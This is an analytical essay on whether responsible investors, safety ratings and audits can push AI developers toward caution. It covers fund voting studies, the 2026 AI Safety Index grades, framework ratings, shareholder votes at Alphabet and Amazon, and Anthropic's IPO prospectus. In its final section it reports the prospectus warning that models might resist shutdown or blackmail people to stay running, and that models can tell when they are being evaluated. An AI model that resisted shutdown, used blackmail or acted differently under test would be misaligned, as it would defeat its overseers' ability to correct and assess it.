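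According to Heath and colleagues, earlier work on signatories and other responsible investment products generally found that they didn't hold companies with better conduct. Among the exceptions, Gibson Brandon and colleagues (2022) found that signatories in the European Union did hold companies with better ratings. As one would expect, signing a general pledge predicts less about a portfolio than selling a fund as socially responsible does, because a responsible fund's prospectus makes a specific promise that savers can hold the fund to.

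Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022) differ from Heath and colleagues for another reason. They studied mutual funds sold as responsible, rather than signatories, and found that these funds held companies with worse records of compliance with labour and environmental rules, but higher environmental and social ratings. In their study, ratings were not correlated with violations, although they were closely correlated with the outcomes that Heath and colleagues measured, such as pollution and injuries. A fund that buys highly rated companies can therefore look responsible when judged by pollution but not when judged by violations.

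Similarly, a fund that chose AI developers by their safety grades could look responsible if a researcher counted the developers' published safety frameworks, but irresponsible if the researcher counted breaches of those frameworks.

### How funds vote when the result is close

A fund's votes should reveal more than its prospectus, since each vote is a decision about a particular company. Michaely, Ordonez-Calafi and Rubio (2024), in *Mutual Funds’ Strategic Voting on Environmental and Social Issues*, identified responsible funds by words in their names, such as "green", "climate" and "impact", and checked all 321 prospectuses. Between 2011 and 2021, these funds backed 59 per cent of environmental and social proposals, compared with 27 per cent for other funds.

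Only 78 of the 1,866 proposals passed. Most of these votes had no chance of changing anything, so they are weak evidence that the funds kept their promise. A fund can safely support a proposal likely to get only 30 per cent of the vote, even if the fund's managers would hate to see it pass.

A responsible-investment fund might dislike a proposal its investors support, because the fund belongs to a larger fund family, a company that runs many funds, most of them with no ethical aims. Suppose the proposal would cost the family *L* if it passed, and the fund's vote has a probability *β* of deciding the result. If the fund votes against its investors' wishes, they notice with probability *μ* and then cost it *k*, for instance by taking their money out. The fund will vote for the proposal as long as *μk* is greater than *βL*.

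For example, suppose *L* is $10 million, *μ* is 2 per cent and *k* is $1 million. Voting no then has an expected cost of $20,000. If the fund has one chance in 10,000 of deciding the result, voting yes has an expected cost to the family of $1,000, so the fund votes yes. If the chance is one in 100, the expected cost is $100,000, so it votes no. Its investors see that it supports most green proposals, and few will check which ones it opposed.

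Michaely and colleagues found this pattern among responsible funds in fund families that had seldom supported environmental and social proposals in the past. On proposals that weren't close, these funds were 21.5 percentage points more likely to vote yes than other funds in the same families. On proposals that received between 45 and 55 per cent of the vote, the gap was 13.1 points smaller, at about 8 points. Responsible funds in families that had supported environmental and social proposals more often didn't vote this way.

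Proposals with close votes might have been worse ones, but the pattern remained when the researchers compared funds from the same family voting on the same proposal. It came entirely from funds sold to institutions, such as pension schemes, which withdrew money if a fund's average support for these proposals was low. In the same families, responsible funds sold to ordinary savers voted just like funds with no ethical aims. Ordinary savers didn't withdraw money over low support, so the funds sold to them had less to gain from pretending to support the proposals.

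Responsible funds cast only 3.4 per cent of the fund votes in the sample, so they would rarely have decided a result alone. The pattern is more useful as a warning that average voting records can mislead. Savers can better judge whether a fund is as responsible as its name suggests from how it votes when the result is close. At AI companies where founders hold most of the votes, close results will be rare, and a fund could support every safety proposal without any risk that one would pass.

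Michaely and colleagues found no such pattern in votes on governance. Shareholders also passed 22 per cent of the 3,398 governance proposals in the same period, compared with 4 per cent of the environmental and social ones. They seem more willing to support a change in how a company is run than a request to spend money for other people's benefit. Governance proposals may therefore be a better route for investors who want AI developers to be more careful.

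### What is known about governance

Heath and colleagues can't say whether responsible funds improve governance, because they hardly measured it. They measured how many directors were women or non-white, as two separate social outcomes, but not how many were independent of management, how companies paid their executives or how boards oversaw risk. These unmeasured features could matter more at an AI developer than most of the 18 outcomes. A board can delay a dangerous model only if its directors hear about the danger and can overrule the chief executive, and an executive whose bonus depends on the release date has a reason not to tell them.

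Renneboog, ter Horst and Zhang (2007), in *The Price of Ethics*, examined 463 responsible funds from 23 countries and offshore centres between 1991 and 2003. Funds that screened companies on governance and social issues earned 2.1 per cent more a year, after adjusting for risk, than funds that didn't. Renneboog and colleagues think screening helped fund managers learn things about companies that other investors didn't know.

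If that is right, the funds made money by picking well-run companies before share prices reflected their quality, and the companies needn't have changed. A higher return also doesn't show that screening put financial pressure on badly run companies. If funds had made capital cheaper for well-run companies, investors in those companies would eventually have earned less, because a lower cost of capital for a company means a lower return for its shareholders. The estimate also combines governance and social screens, so it isn't clear how much governance contributed.

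More direct evidence comes from campaigns about specific practices. Ferri and Sandino (2009) studied shareholder proposals asking companies to count employees' stock options as an expense, and Ertimur and colleagues (2011) studied proposals on executive pay. Both found that shareholders had more influence over these practices after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. But responsible-investment funds were only some of the shareholders involved, so neither study isolates the funds' effect.

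### What companies do when an investor asks

*Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015) describes a study by Karakaş, Elroy Dimson and Xi Li of one large asset manager committed to responsible investment. Between 1999 and 2009 the manager began 2,152 attempts to change something at 613 American companies. The company made the change in 18 per cent of cases, and these successful attempts took an average of two or three contacts and nearly a year and a half.

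Requests to companies succeeded 24 per cent of the time on governance and 13 per cent of the time on environmental and social issues. Among the latter, about 18 per cent of requests on environmental management and 17 per cent of those on labour standards succeeded, but fewer than 10 per cent of those on human rights or public health did. These rates are slightly too low because the data end in mid-2009, when some companies were still considering recent requests.

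Karakaş and his co-authors also measured governance using the entrenchment index, which counts six devices that protect managers from shareholders, such as rules under which only some directors face election each year. In the two years after a successful engagement, companies' scores improved compared with those of companies that had refused a request. This result combines engagements on environmental, social and governance issues, so the companies may have become more open to shareholders generally.

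A better score on this index could be a bad sign for an AI developer, because the index treats any protection from shareholders as poor governance, and a board may need some protection to go through with an expensive delay. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of its seven directors, exists partly to provide that protection. An investor who wanted more caution from Anthropic might therefore want to keep an arrangement that governance campaigners would oppose at most other companies.

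A more basic problem with the success rates is that the manager chose its targets. It tended to approach large, mature companies that were performing poorly, had weak governance and cared about their reputations. Such companies may be under pressure from others too. Nearly half of the engagements came within a week after public news about the company. In one case, the manager recorded a success when a technology company announced a recycling plan after being contacted three times. But Greenpeace had already been demanding that the company become greener, and the company might have announced the plan anyway.

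Companies also chose whether to agree, which makes the financial results hard to interpret. Over the year after the first contact, the shares of companies that agreed beat those of similar-sized companies by 7.1 per cent, while the shares of companies that refused did no better or worse. Profitability and sales per employee also improved after successful environmental and social engagements, compared with unsuccessful ones. The changes may have been good for business, but it's also plausible that companies with competent managers and spare cash were more likely to agree and would have done well anyway. To find out, an investor would have to list suitable companies, approach half of them at random and see how many of the others made the same changes.

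Even so, engagement looks more promising than adding money to a responsible fund. The manager owned only about 0.1 per cent of a typical target, so its votes or threats to sell can't have put much pressure on many companies. It still had some success, particularly when it worked with other investors or had already persuaded the same company to change something else.

This is compatible with the study of star ratings finding no effect. Suppose responsible funds had asked every company they owned to pollute less, 13 per cent had agreed, and each of those had cut its pollution by a tenth. Average pollution would have fallen by 1.3 per cent, but Heath and colleagues could reliably detect only a fall of about 17 per cent. Engagement could therefore work at some companies without producing a detectable change in the average. But if the average effect is that small, funds that promise to improve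 the companies they hold are promising too much.

Other studies of engagement don't remove the doubt about targets. Mirova's *Shareholder Engagement on Environmental, Social, and Governance Performance* describes one by Tamas Barko, Martijn Cremers and Luc Renneboog, who used 847 cases completed between 2005 and 2014. Most of the contacts were private, which makes it hard for outsiders to check what an investor asked for and whether the company had already planned to do it. Mirova's *Responsible Investing Strategies* summarises a 2020 review of the choice facing the University of Cambridge's endowment. The review found support for engagement and more mixed evidence on divestment. This verdict is not very independent, because Dimson co-wrote the review and Mirova is an asset manager that sells responsible investments.

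Leading AI developers have several of the features associated with investors' success in changing firms. Most are large, well known and rich enough to pay for changes, and some sell directly to the public. But founders' control makes it easier for these developers to refuse investors' requests, and a developer that took 18 months to agree to outside testing could release several models in the meantime.

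## How AI developers' safety is rated, and by what standards

A fund that wants to choose AI developers by their conduct, or to press a careless one to change, first has to know which developers are careful. Few fund managers can judge whether a company has properly tested a model for its ability to help people make biological weapons, so most would rely on an outside rater. One such rater is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. In July it published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026), which grades all nine leading developers. The Institute hopes the grades will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

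### How the Institute arrives at a grade

The Institute starts with the companies that have the most capable models, according to a public leaderboard called Arena. It also includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. When it chose companies in April, DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the Institute kept DeepSeek for one more edition because the company was still investing heavily in advanced AI.

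Staff then collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators): tests for dangerous capabilities, and access for outside testers before release.
- **Current harms** (9): results on safety benchmarks, privacy, known incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks** (4): how the developer's published framework identifies, measures and limits severe risks, and who is responsible for it.
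- **Existential safety** (4): plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability** (4): the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing** (10): openness about how models should behave, incident reports, voluntary codes and positions on new laws.

The evidence runs to 3 June 2026 and comes from company documents, research papers, benchmarks, news reports and a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies answered. Staff arrange it in grading sheets that list the facts on each indicator for each company. The sheets also explain Chinese regulation, because Chinese developers work under draft laws and government standards in areas where American developers make voluntary commitments.

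Seven outside experts read the sheets. They include Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Each expert gives every company a letter grade in the domains they know, using a written scale instead of comparing the companies with one another. In governance, for example, an A requires enforceable accountability at every level of the company, and an F means the company has no credible system. The Institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer can treat a company's military work as decisive while another ignores it.

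An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero, with steps of 0.3 or 0.4 for pluses and minuses. The Institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

| Developer | Score | Grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
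| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

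Because the six domains count equally, each indicator counts for more in a domain with fewer indicators. If reviewers weight the indicators within a domain equally, each of the four on existential safety makes up about 4.2 per cent of the final score, and each of the ten on information sharing makes up about 1.7 per cent.

The overall grades match the scores rounded down. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points, OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. One reviewer changing their mind could easily shift a score by more than that. The Institute gives OpenAI a C in its tables but a C+ in the accompanying text, which would matter to a fund with a minimum grade of C+.

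### Three rules applied to the same scores

A best-in-class fund that bought the top third of rated developers would choose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and would still choose them if every score were halved.

A fund that required at least a B could not hold any of the developers, because even Anthropic is 0.34 points short. A fund that excluded developers with an overall F would drop xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral and could hold the other six, including two with a D-. If it also excluded developers with an F in any single domain, it would drop Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which all failed on existential safety, and be left with the same three companies as under the top-third rule.

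The rules also differ in which developers they give a reason to improve. To enter the top third, Meta would have to gain 0.69 points on Google DeepMind, or about two grade steps in every domain. That is a lot of work for an uncertain reward, and Google DeepMind has little reason to fear losing its place. A minimum of B would put pressure on Anthropic, which would need to rise about one step in every domain. Excluding overall Fs would put the most pressure on xAI, which would need to rise only about one step in a single domain to pass.

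A fund could both refuse to invest in developers graded F and buy extra shares in any that reached a B. Developers at both ends of the ranking would then have a target within reach, though Meta and Google DeepMind would still be far from both thresholds.

How much pressure a screening rule creates also depends on which companies' shares investors can buy. DeepSeek and Mistral are private, so a stock market fund that excluded companies with an overall F grade would only have to avoid SpaceX, the parent of xAI. A fund that wanted to hold the whole top third would have to wait for OpenAI to go public.

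### What other raters measure

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, rates what developers promise in their safety frameworks. Its first ratings, in 2024, also covered research papers and the documents that developers publish with each model. It later stopped rating these other documents because large companies publish more of them, and because they describe what a company did once without committing it to do the same again.

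*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's method to the frameworks of 12 companies. It uses 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it is willing to accept. Each framework gets a score from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, and a firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

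Of the 12 companies rated, Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best provision among the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could improve a great deal by borrowing from their competitors. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest in governance, where the median was 20 per cent and the combined score was 75. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in detail.

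Two of these scores should be read with some caution. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent. They also scored a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026. One of the Institute's reviewers thought the new version had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" by weakening the company's promise to pause development.

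Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether companies had kept promises they made to the American government in 2023 and 2024. They turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83.3 per cent, Anthropic 80.0 and Google 76.7. Apple came last with 13.3, and the average was 53.3.

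A high score here means a company did what it had promised, and some of the promises were easy to keep. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they didn't make models that produce either.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how open developers are. Its 100 indicators cover how a company built its model, what the model can do and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored in the middle. A high score is weak evidence of safety, because a developer can be very open about a model it has done little to make safe.

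### Where the ratings agree

The three ratings that look at safety practices or promises put five of the largest American developers in a similar order.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 76.7% (Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 66.7% |
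| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | made no commitment |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in each column, and xAI comes last in both ratings that include it. An investor can be fairly confident that Anthropic and OpenAI have more safety practices on paper than Meta or xAI. But the ratings are not independent. The Institute takes its safety framework indicators from SaferAI and uses SaferAI's evidence for them, so an error by SaferAI could affect both ratings. All the raters also read many of the same company documents.

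In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance conduct. They found an average correlation of 0.54 between the agencies' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They attributed 38 per cent of the divergence to agencies considering different kinds of conduct, 56 per cent to agencies measuring the same kind of conduct in different ways, and 6 per cent to the weights agencies gave to each kind.

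Ratings of Google DeepMind and Meta disagree largely because they cover different things. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because its framework describes specific ways a disaster could happen, while Google DeepMind's relies more on vague phrases. AI Lab Watch, a website that also counts other safety work such as published research, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

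The two assessments treat companies without a published safety framework differently. Stelling and colleagues left out Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud because neither has published one. The Institute's reviewers gave both a D- for safety frameworks, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has published a framework, got a D, only one step higher.

Even raters who use the same questions and documents can reach different answers. Two researchers in the White House study separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 75.6 per cent of them, compared with about half if they had guessed at random. The whole team then discussed the other 117 cases and settled on a score for each, so the final figures look more certain than the process that produced them.

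Changing the weights of the six domains could not alter the top third of the Institute's ranking, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher grade in every domain than any of the other six companies. Lower down, the weights can decide which companies investors exclude. xAI failed on current harms, after reports that people had used its Grok models to produce sexual images of minors. Without that domain, it would score about the same as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, so an investor concerned only with future catastrophes would have little reason to treat it differently from those two.

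Investors can adjust for differences in how raters weight issues by reweighting the scores in a spreadsheet, and for differences in scope by choosing a rating that covers what they care about. Differences in measurement are harder to resolve because someone has to find out which rater is right about the company.

### Disclosure and conduct

The most serious objection to these ratings is that developers can raise their scores by publishing more, whatever they actually do. xAI released Grok 4 without the safety document that usually accompanies a new model, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. An early draft of that framework had also set limits on certain dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the limits on hacking ability, and xAI removed the limits from the final version a month after releasing the model. A rating of frameworks can penalise xAI for the missing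 limits, but it also gives the company credit for promising to publish results, even though xAI had already broken that promise.

Raters can also penalise a company for sensible secrecy. Wang and colleagues scored 11 of the 16 companies zero on protecting their models' weights from theft. Some may have had poor security, but others may not have wanted to describe their defences to thieves. The Institute doesn't grade the protection of weights, because developers rarely disclose enough about it. Investors therefore get almost no information about whether a criminal or a foreign government could steal a dangerous model.

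The Institute's reviewers also consider conduct, which partly answers this objection. They thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. They also marked down OpenAI and Google DeepMind over lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicides.

But the Institute learns about misconduct mostly from journalists, lawsuits and whistleblowers, who don't watch every company equally closely. It found no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers gave these companies credit for that, while others thought there was nothing to assess.

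Disclosure has some value of its own, because outsiders can hold a company to a promise only if they know about it. A California law now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety framework. The fine is tiny for a company worth more than $1 trillion, but a public finding that it had broken its commitments could cost it much more. The law could also encourage developers to promise less.

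### Claims that nobody has checked

The Institute assumes that companies' official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. One of its indicators is whether independent experts have checked a developer's own safety tests and its interpretation of the results. The grading sheet lists "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies.

Several developers let outsiders test their models before release, which is useful but falls short of an independent check. OpenAI told the Institute that no outside tester of its GPT-5.5 model had continuous access for more than three weeks, and that its own staff were already using the model widely before outside testing finished. OpenAI also has the final say over which of the testers' findings appear in its official safety document, as Google DeepMind does over its own reports. Both companies offer to pay testers but say that payment never depends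 on the results.

Agreement between raters doesn't show that their ratings are accurate, because they could all believe the same false claim.

### A rater with a cause

The Institute also campaigns, and in October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The index's indicators include whether a company has endorsed that statement and whether it answered the Institute's survey. An investor could reasonably object that a developer's refusal to do either is weak evidence of whether its models are safe.

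If indicators are weighted equally within each domain, these two make up about 3.3 per cent of the total. Going from zero to an A on the survey indicator alone would add about 0.07 points to a company's score. xAI, a division of SpaceX, didn't answer the survey and missed a D- by 0.05 points. A fund that excluded companies graded F could therefore have sold SpaceX because xAI hadn't answered the survey.

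The reviewers probably gave these indicators less weight than that. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement. Alibaba Cloud did neither, yet both got a D for information sharing. The leaders of the three top-ranked companies haven't endorsed the statement, so a company doesn't need to agree with the Institute's campaign to rank highly.

Counting the survey is also defensible. It covers matters that companies seldom publish, such as their financial ties to outside testers, and when a company refuses to answer, investors are less able to judge it.

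The Future of Life Institute's views may have more influence through the domains it chose and the reviewers it invited. It devotes a domain to existential safety, and it judges companies on whether they support regulation. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, and another, David Krueger, told the Institute that the companies' lack of progress on safety plans was "scandalous". The reviewers marked Mistral down because its leaders have played down the risks of advanced AI, so if Mistral is right about those risks, part of its bad grade is a penalty for disagreeing.

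Investors who share this concern can ignore the existential safety and information sharing domains, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta would still hold the first four places in the same order. The Institute also publishes its evidence, so sceptical investors can read the grading sheets and reach their own conclusions. But it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C came from seven similar grades or a mix of high and low ones.

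### What an independent audit could add

An auditor could check claims that a rater has to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts use confidential information to examine AI developers. Auditors might inspect a model's inner workings, see how much computing power each team gets, read records of safety decisions and interview staff. They would publish their conclusions but leave out sensitive details.

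A developer could show its defences against theft of model weights to an auditor who had signed a confidentiality agreement. Investors would then learn whether the defences met a standard, without thieves learning how they worked.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice, in which auditors mostly examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, which Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach soon, auditors see more confidential material and examine the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. An investor who reads that a developer has "passed an audit" therefore also needs to know the level of assurance.

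A more accurate rating could also change what developers do. In the earlier example of a $2 billion delay, the developer held back its model only if the rating was right more than 62.5 per cent of the time. An audit that raised accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent would therefore lead the developer to delay, even if investors put no more money behind the rating.

Careful developers would also gain an advantage over competitors that make the same claims without doing the work. Brundage and colleagues argue that insurers and large customers could use audits too, instead of each investigating a developer themselves. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or assess AI systems, so they could benefit if audits became common. Trager and two of the SaferAI researchers who scored the safety frameworks are also authors. Investors should not treat support from these groups as entirely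 independent, though the overlap doesn't make the argument wrong.

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before auditors take jobs with companies they have examined. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on developers.

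Audits would need frequent updates, too. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and graded Anthropic largely on its Claude Opus 4.7 model. Anthropic released a more capable model, Fable 5, the same month, so part of the grade was out of date before the Institute published it. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse when the facts behind them change, and that a new model or a serious incident trigger another review.

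Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the findings. Investors will then have a regular, mandatory check on developers' claims.

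The audit will mainly cover whether a developer has met its legal duties to publish a safety framework and follow it. An auditor could therefore approve a company that had kept every promise in a very weak framework. Vague promises are also harder to audit, since it is difficult to prove that a company failed to do something it had only said it might consider. Investors would still need a rating like the one by Stelling and colleagues to judge whether the framework was worth following.

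## What investors, lenders and insurers have done about AI developers

A safety rating can affect an AI developer through its investors only if they act on the rating. So far, investors have mostly asked about other things. Alphabet's shareholders have filed proposals about AI every year since 2024, on subjects such as misinformation, training data and advertising. None of the ten proposals on the 2026 ballot covered how Google DeepMind decides whether a model is safe to release.

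### Votes at Alphabet

All ten proposals failed at Alphabet's annual meeting on 5 June 2026. The company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held 52.7 per cent of the votes through special shares with ten votes each. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, estimates how the proposals would have done without those shares.

| Proposal | Votes in favour | Estimate without ten-vote shares |
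|---|---|---|
| Equal votes for all shares | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Report on handling of users' and cloud customers' data | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |

The estimates assume that all holders of ten-vote shares voted with the board. If some of them did not vote or backed a proposal, outside support was lower, so the figures on the right are upper limits. Even so, outside support for two of the AI proposals may have been at least as high as the 2026 average for shareholder proposals across all companies, which was 27.9 per cent according to *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026).

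Support for AI proposals isn't growing, though. The proposal on training data, from a conservative advocacy group, won 12.3 per cent in 2025 and 12.2 per cent in 2026. Support also varies widely by subject. In 2025, a proposal on AI-driven advertising and human rights won about 14 per cent and one on discrimination by generative AI won less than 0.5 per cent, based on the totals in TechGraph's *Alphabet shareholders reject all 13 proposals, re-elect entire board*.

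The 2026 proposal closest to model safety asked the board to give the audit committee formal oversight of "the responsible development and deployment" of AI and of risks to human rights, according to *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment*, a page in the resolutions database of the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI). SHARE, a Canadian non-profit that advises pension funds, filed the proposal together with the asset manager Parnassus and the pension provider PFA.

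Alphabet's board replied that it had already created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this as the only change that any of the ten proposals could have brought about, but the evidence for a link is thin. Trillium's *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024) had proposed adding AI to a committee's charter, so the board already knew that shareholders cared about the subject, but it could have had many other reasons to set up a risk committee. The new committee met once in 2025. SHARE (2026) thought that things had got worse, because the board had "eliminated clear accountability" for AI's risks.

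SHARE may not get a second vote on its proposal, which won 3.7 per cent support. Shareholders have a right to resubmit a proposal only if it wins at least 5 per cent in its first year. Without the ten-vote shares, this one might have won 10 per cent. Founders' control can therefore keep a subject off later ballots as well as defeat the original proposal.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced that it would vote for a shareholder proposal on customers' data, against the wishes of Alphabet's management (Nolan (2026), in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). The proposal concerned whether gaps in Alphabet's oversight could let governments use its cloud and AI services for surveillance, censorship or targeting. More than 40 investors with $1.15 trillion under management campaigned for it, though their Alphabet shares were worth only about $2.2 billion, or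 0.05 per cent of the company. They told Nolan that they didn't expect to win but hoped the pressure would lead to a review.

An investor who wants a proposal to pass at Alphabet has to persuade at least one of its founders, because Page held 27.4 per cent of the votes and Brin 25.3 per cent, which together make a majority. At the 2026 turnout, a proposal backed by only one of them would have needed about half of the votes cast by other shareholders. Investors who care about AI safety might do better to spend a year talking to Brin than to file another proposal, though outsiders could not easily check the result.

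### Proposals that never reach a vote

Amazon has no founder with a majority, so its shareholders should have more influence. But by February 2026 it had decided to leave at least seven of their proposals off the ballot, on subjects that included AI, plastics and lobbying, according to Grogan-Fenn (2026), in *Resolution Rejections*. American companies used to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to agree that they could exclude a proposal. For the 2026 season, the SEC stopped giving a view on almost all of these requests. It told Amazon only that it would "not object", and relied on the opinion of Amazon's own lawyers.

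Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that shareholders brought fewer proposals on social issues at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in 2026 than in 2024, in line with a fall across the market.

Some of Amazon shareholders' most pressing questions about AI are about money. For the 2027 meeting, the SOC Investment Group (2026) has drafted a proposal asking Amazon to report what it earns on its data centres, its own models and its stakes in AI developers. The group points out that Amazon will spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, and that its shares fell 7 per cent after third-quarter spending came in nearly $19 billion above analysts' estimates. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, so an investor who presses Amazon for quicker returns on that stake also puts a little pressure on Anthropic to earn more money sooner.

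In Canada, the investors' group MÉDAC asked 14 companies to sign the government's code of conduct on AI. Shareholders at nine of them voted the proposal down, and MÉDAC withdrew it at some others, including Power Corporation, after talks (BetaKit's *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (2026)). These companies mostly use AI rather than develop it, and signing a voluntary code requires little of them. BetaKit notes that proposals on responsible AI have become more common but few have led to meaningful action.

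### Buying and refusing shares

No fund appears to have publicly bought or refused an AI developer's shares because of how carefully the developer tests and controls its models. The investors who objected to Alphabet's government contracts came closest, but they were worried about surveillance and war, and they voted their shares rather than selling them. Some funds may have made such decisions privately, since most investors don't explain their exclusions.

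This is not very surprising, because until 2026 a stock market fund couldn't buy shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, so it had very few developers to choose between. By then, Norway's fund, the investor most likely to publish its reasons, had suspended ethical exclusions.

Private investors had more opportunity to set safety conditions, because they could have made them part of a funding round. But the terms of private rounds are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's backers asked for any. A stock market flotation is easier to study, because the company has to publish a prospectus and the public can see how investors respond.

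### What Anthropic told its buyers

Nearly a third of Anthropic's prospectus is about risk, compared with about 14 per cent of SpaceX's. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation. Anthropic also plans to use its models to build their successors, and it told investors that a model could pass on flaws that are hard to detect and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them properly.

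The passage on testing in Anthropic's prospectus may be the most useful one for an investor. Models can sometimes tell when someone is evaluating them. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes a draft of the prospectus in which Anthropic concedes that this places "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". If the developer itself can't be sure how safe its models are, an outside rater reading the developer's test results can't be either. In the earlier model, this lowers *τ*, the probability that a rating is right, for every developer.

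Anthropic described safety work in the draft as expensive, with unclear returns, but gave no figure for its spending. It had said separately that safety took about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July. One week is too little to judge by, and an investor comparing developers would need the same figure from all of them every quarter.

Jay Ritter, who studies flotations at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks. Shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger that the company warned them about, so a long list isn't necessarily a sign of candour. thezvi, who read Anthropic's prospectus closely, thought that it played the danger down. In his reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling its models as a fairly ordinary problem because it wants to look like a normal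 company.

He also noticed that Anthropic's promise to slow down is conditional. The company has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside it, but would slow its development only if the rest of the industry slowed too. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe (Hindustan Times). Both statements can be true if he was talking about holding back a model that had failed its tests and the condition in the prospectus applies to the general pace of development. But an investor who bought the shares because of the speech should know about the condition.

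The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concluded that public shareholders would have "zero voice" in how the company is run, because Anthropic's founders keep a majority of ordinary votes. thezvi adds that the founders and employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which makes the trust a weaker check on them than its power to elect directors suggests.

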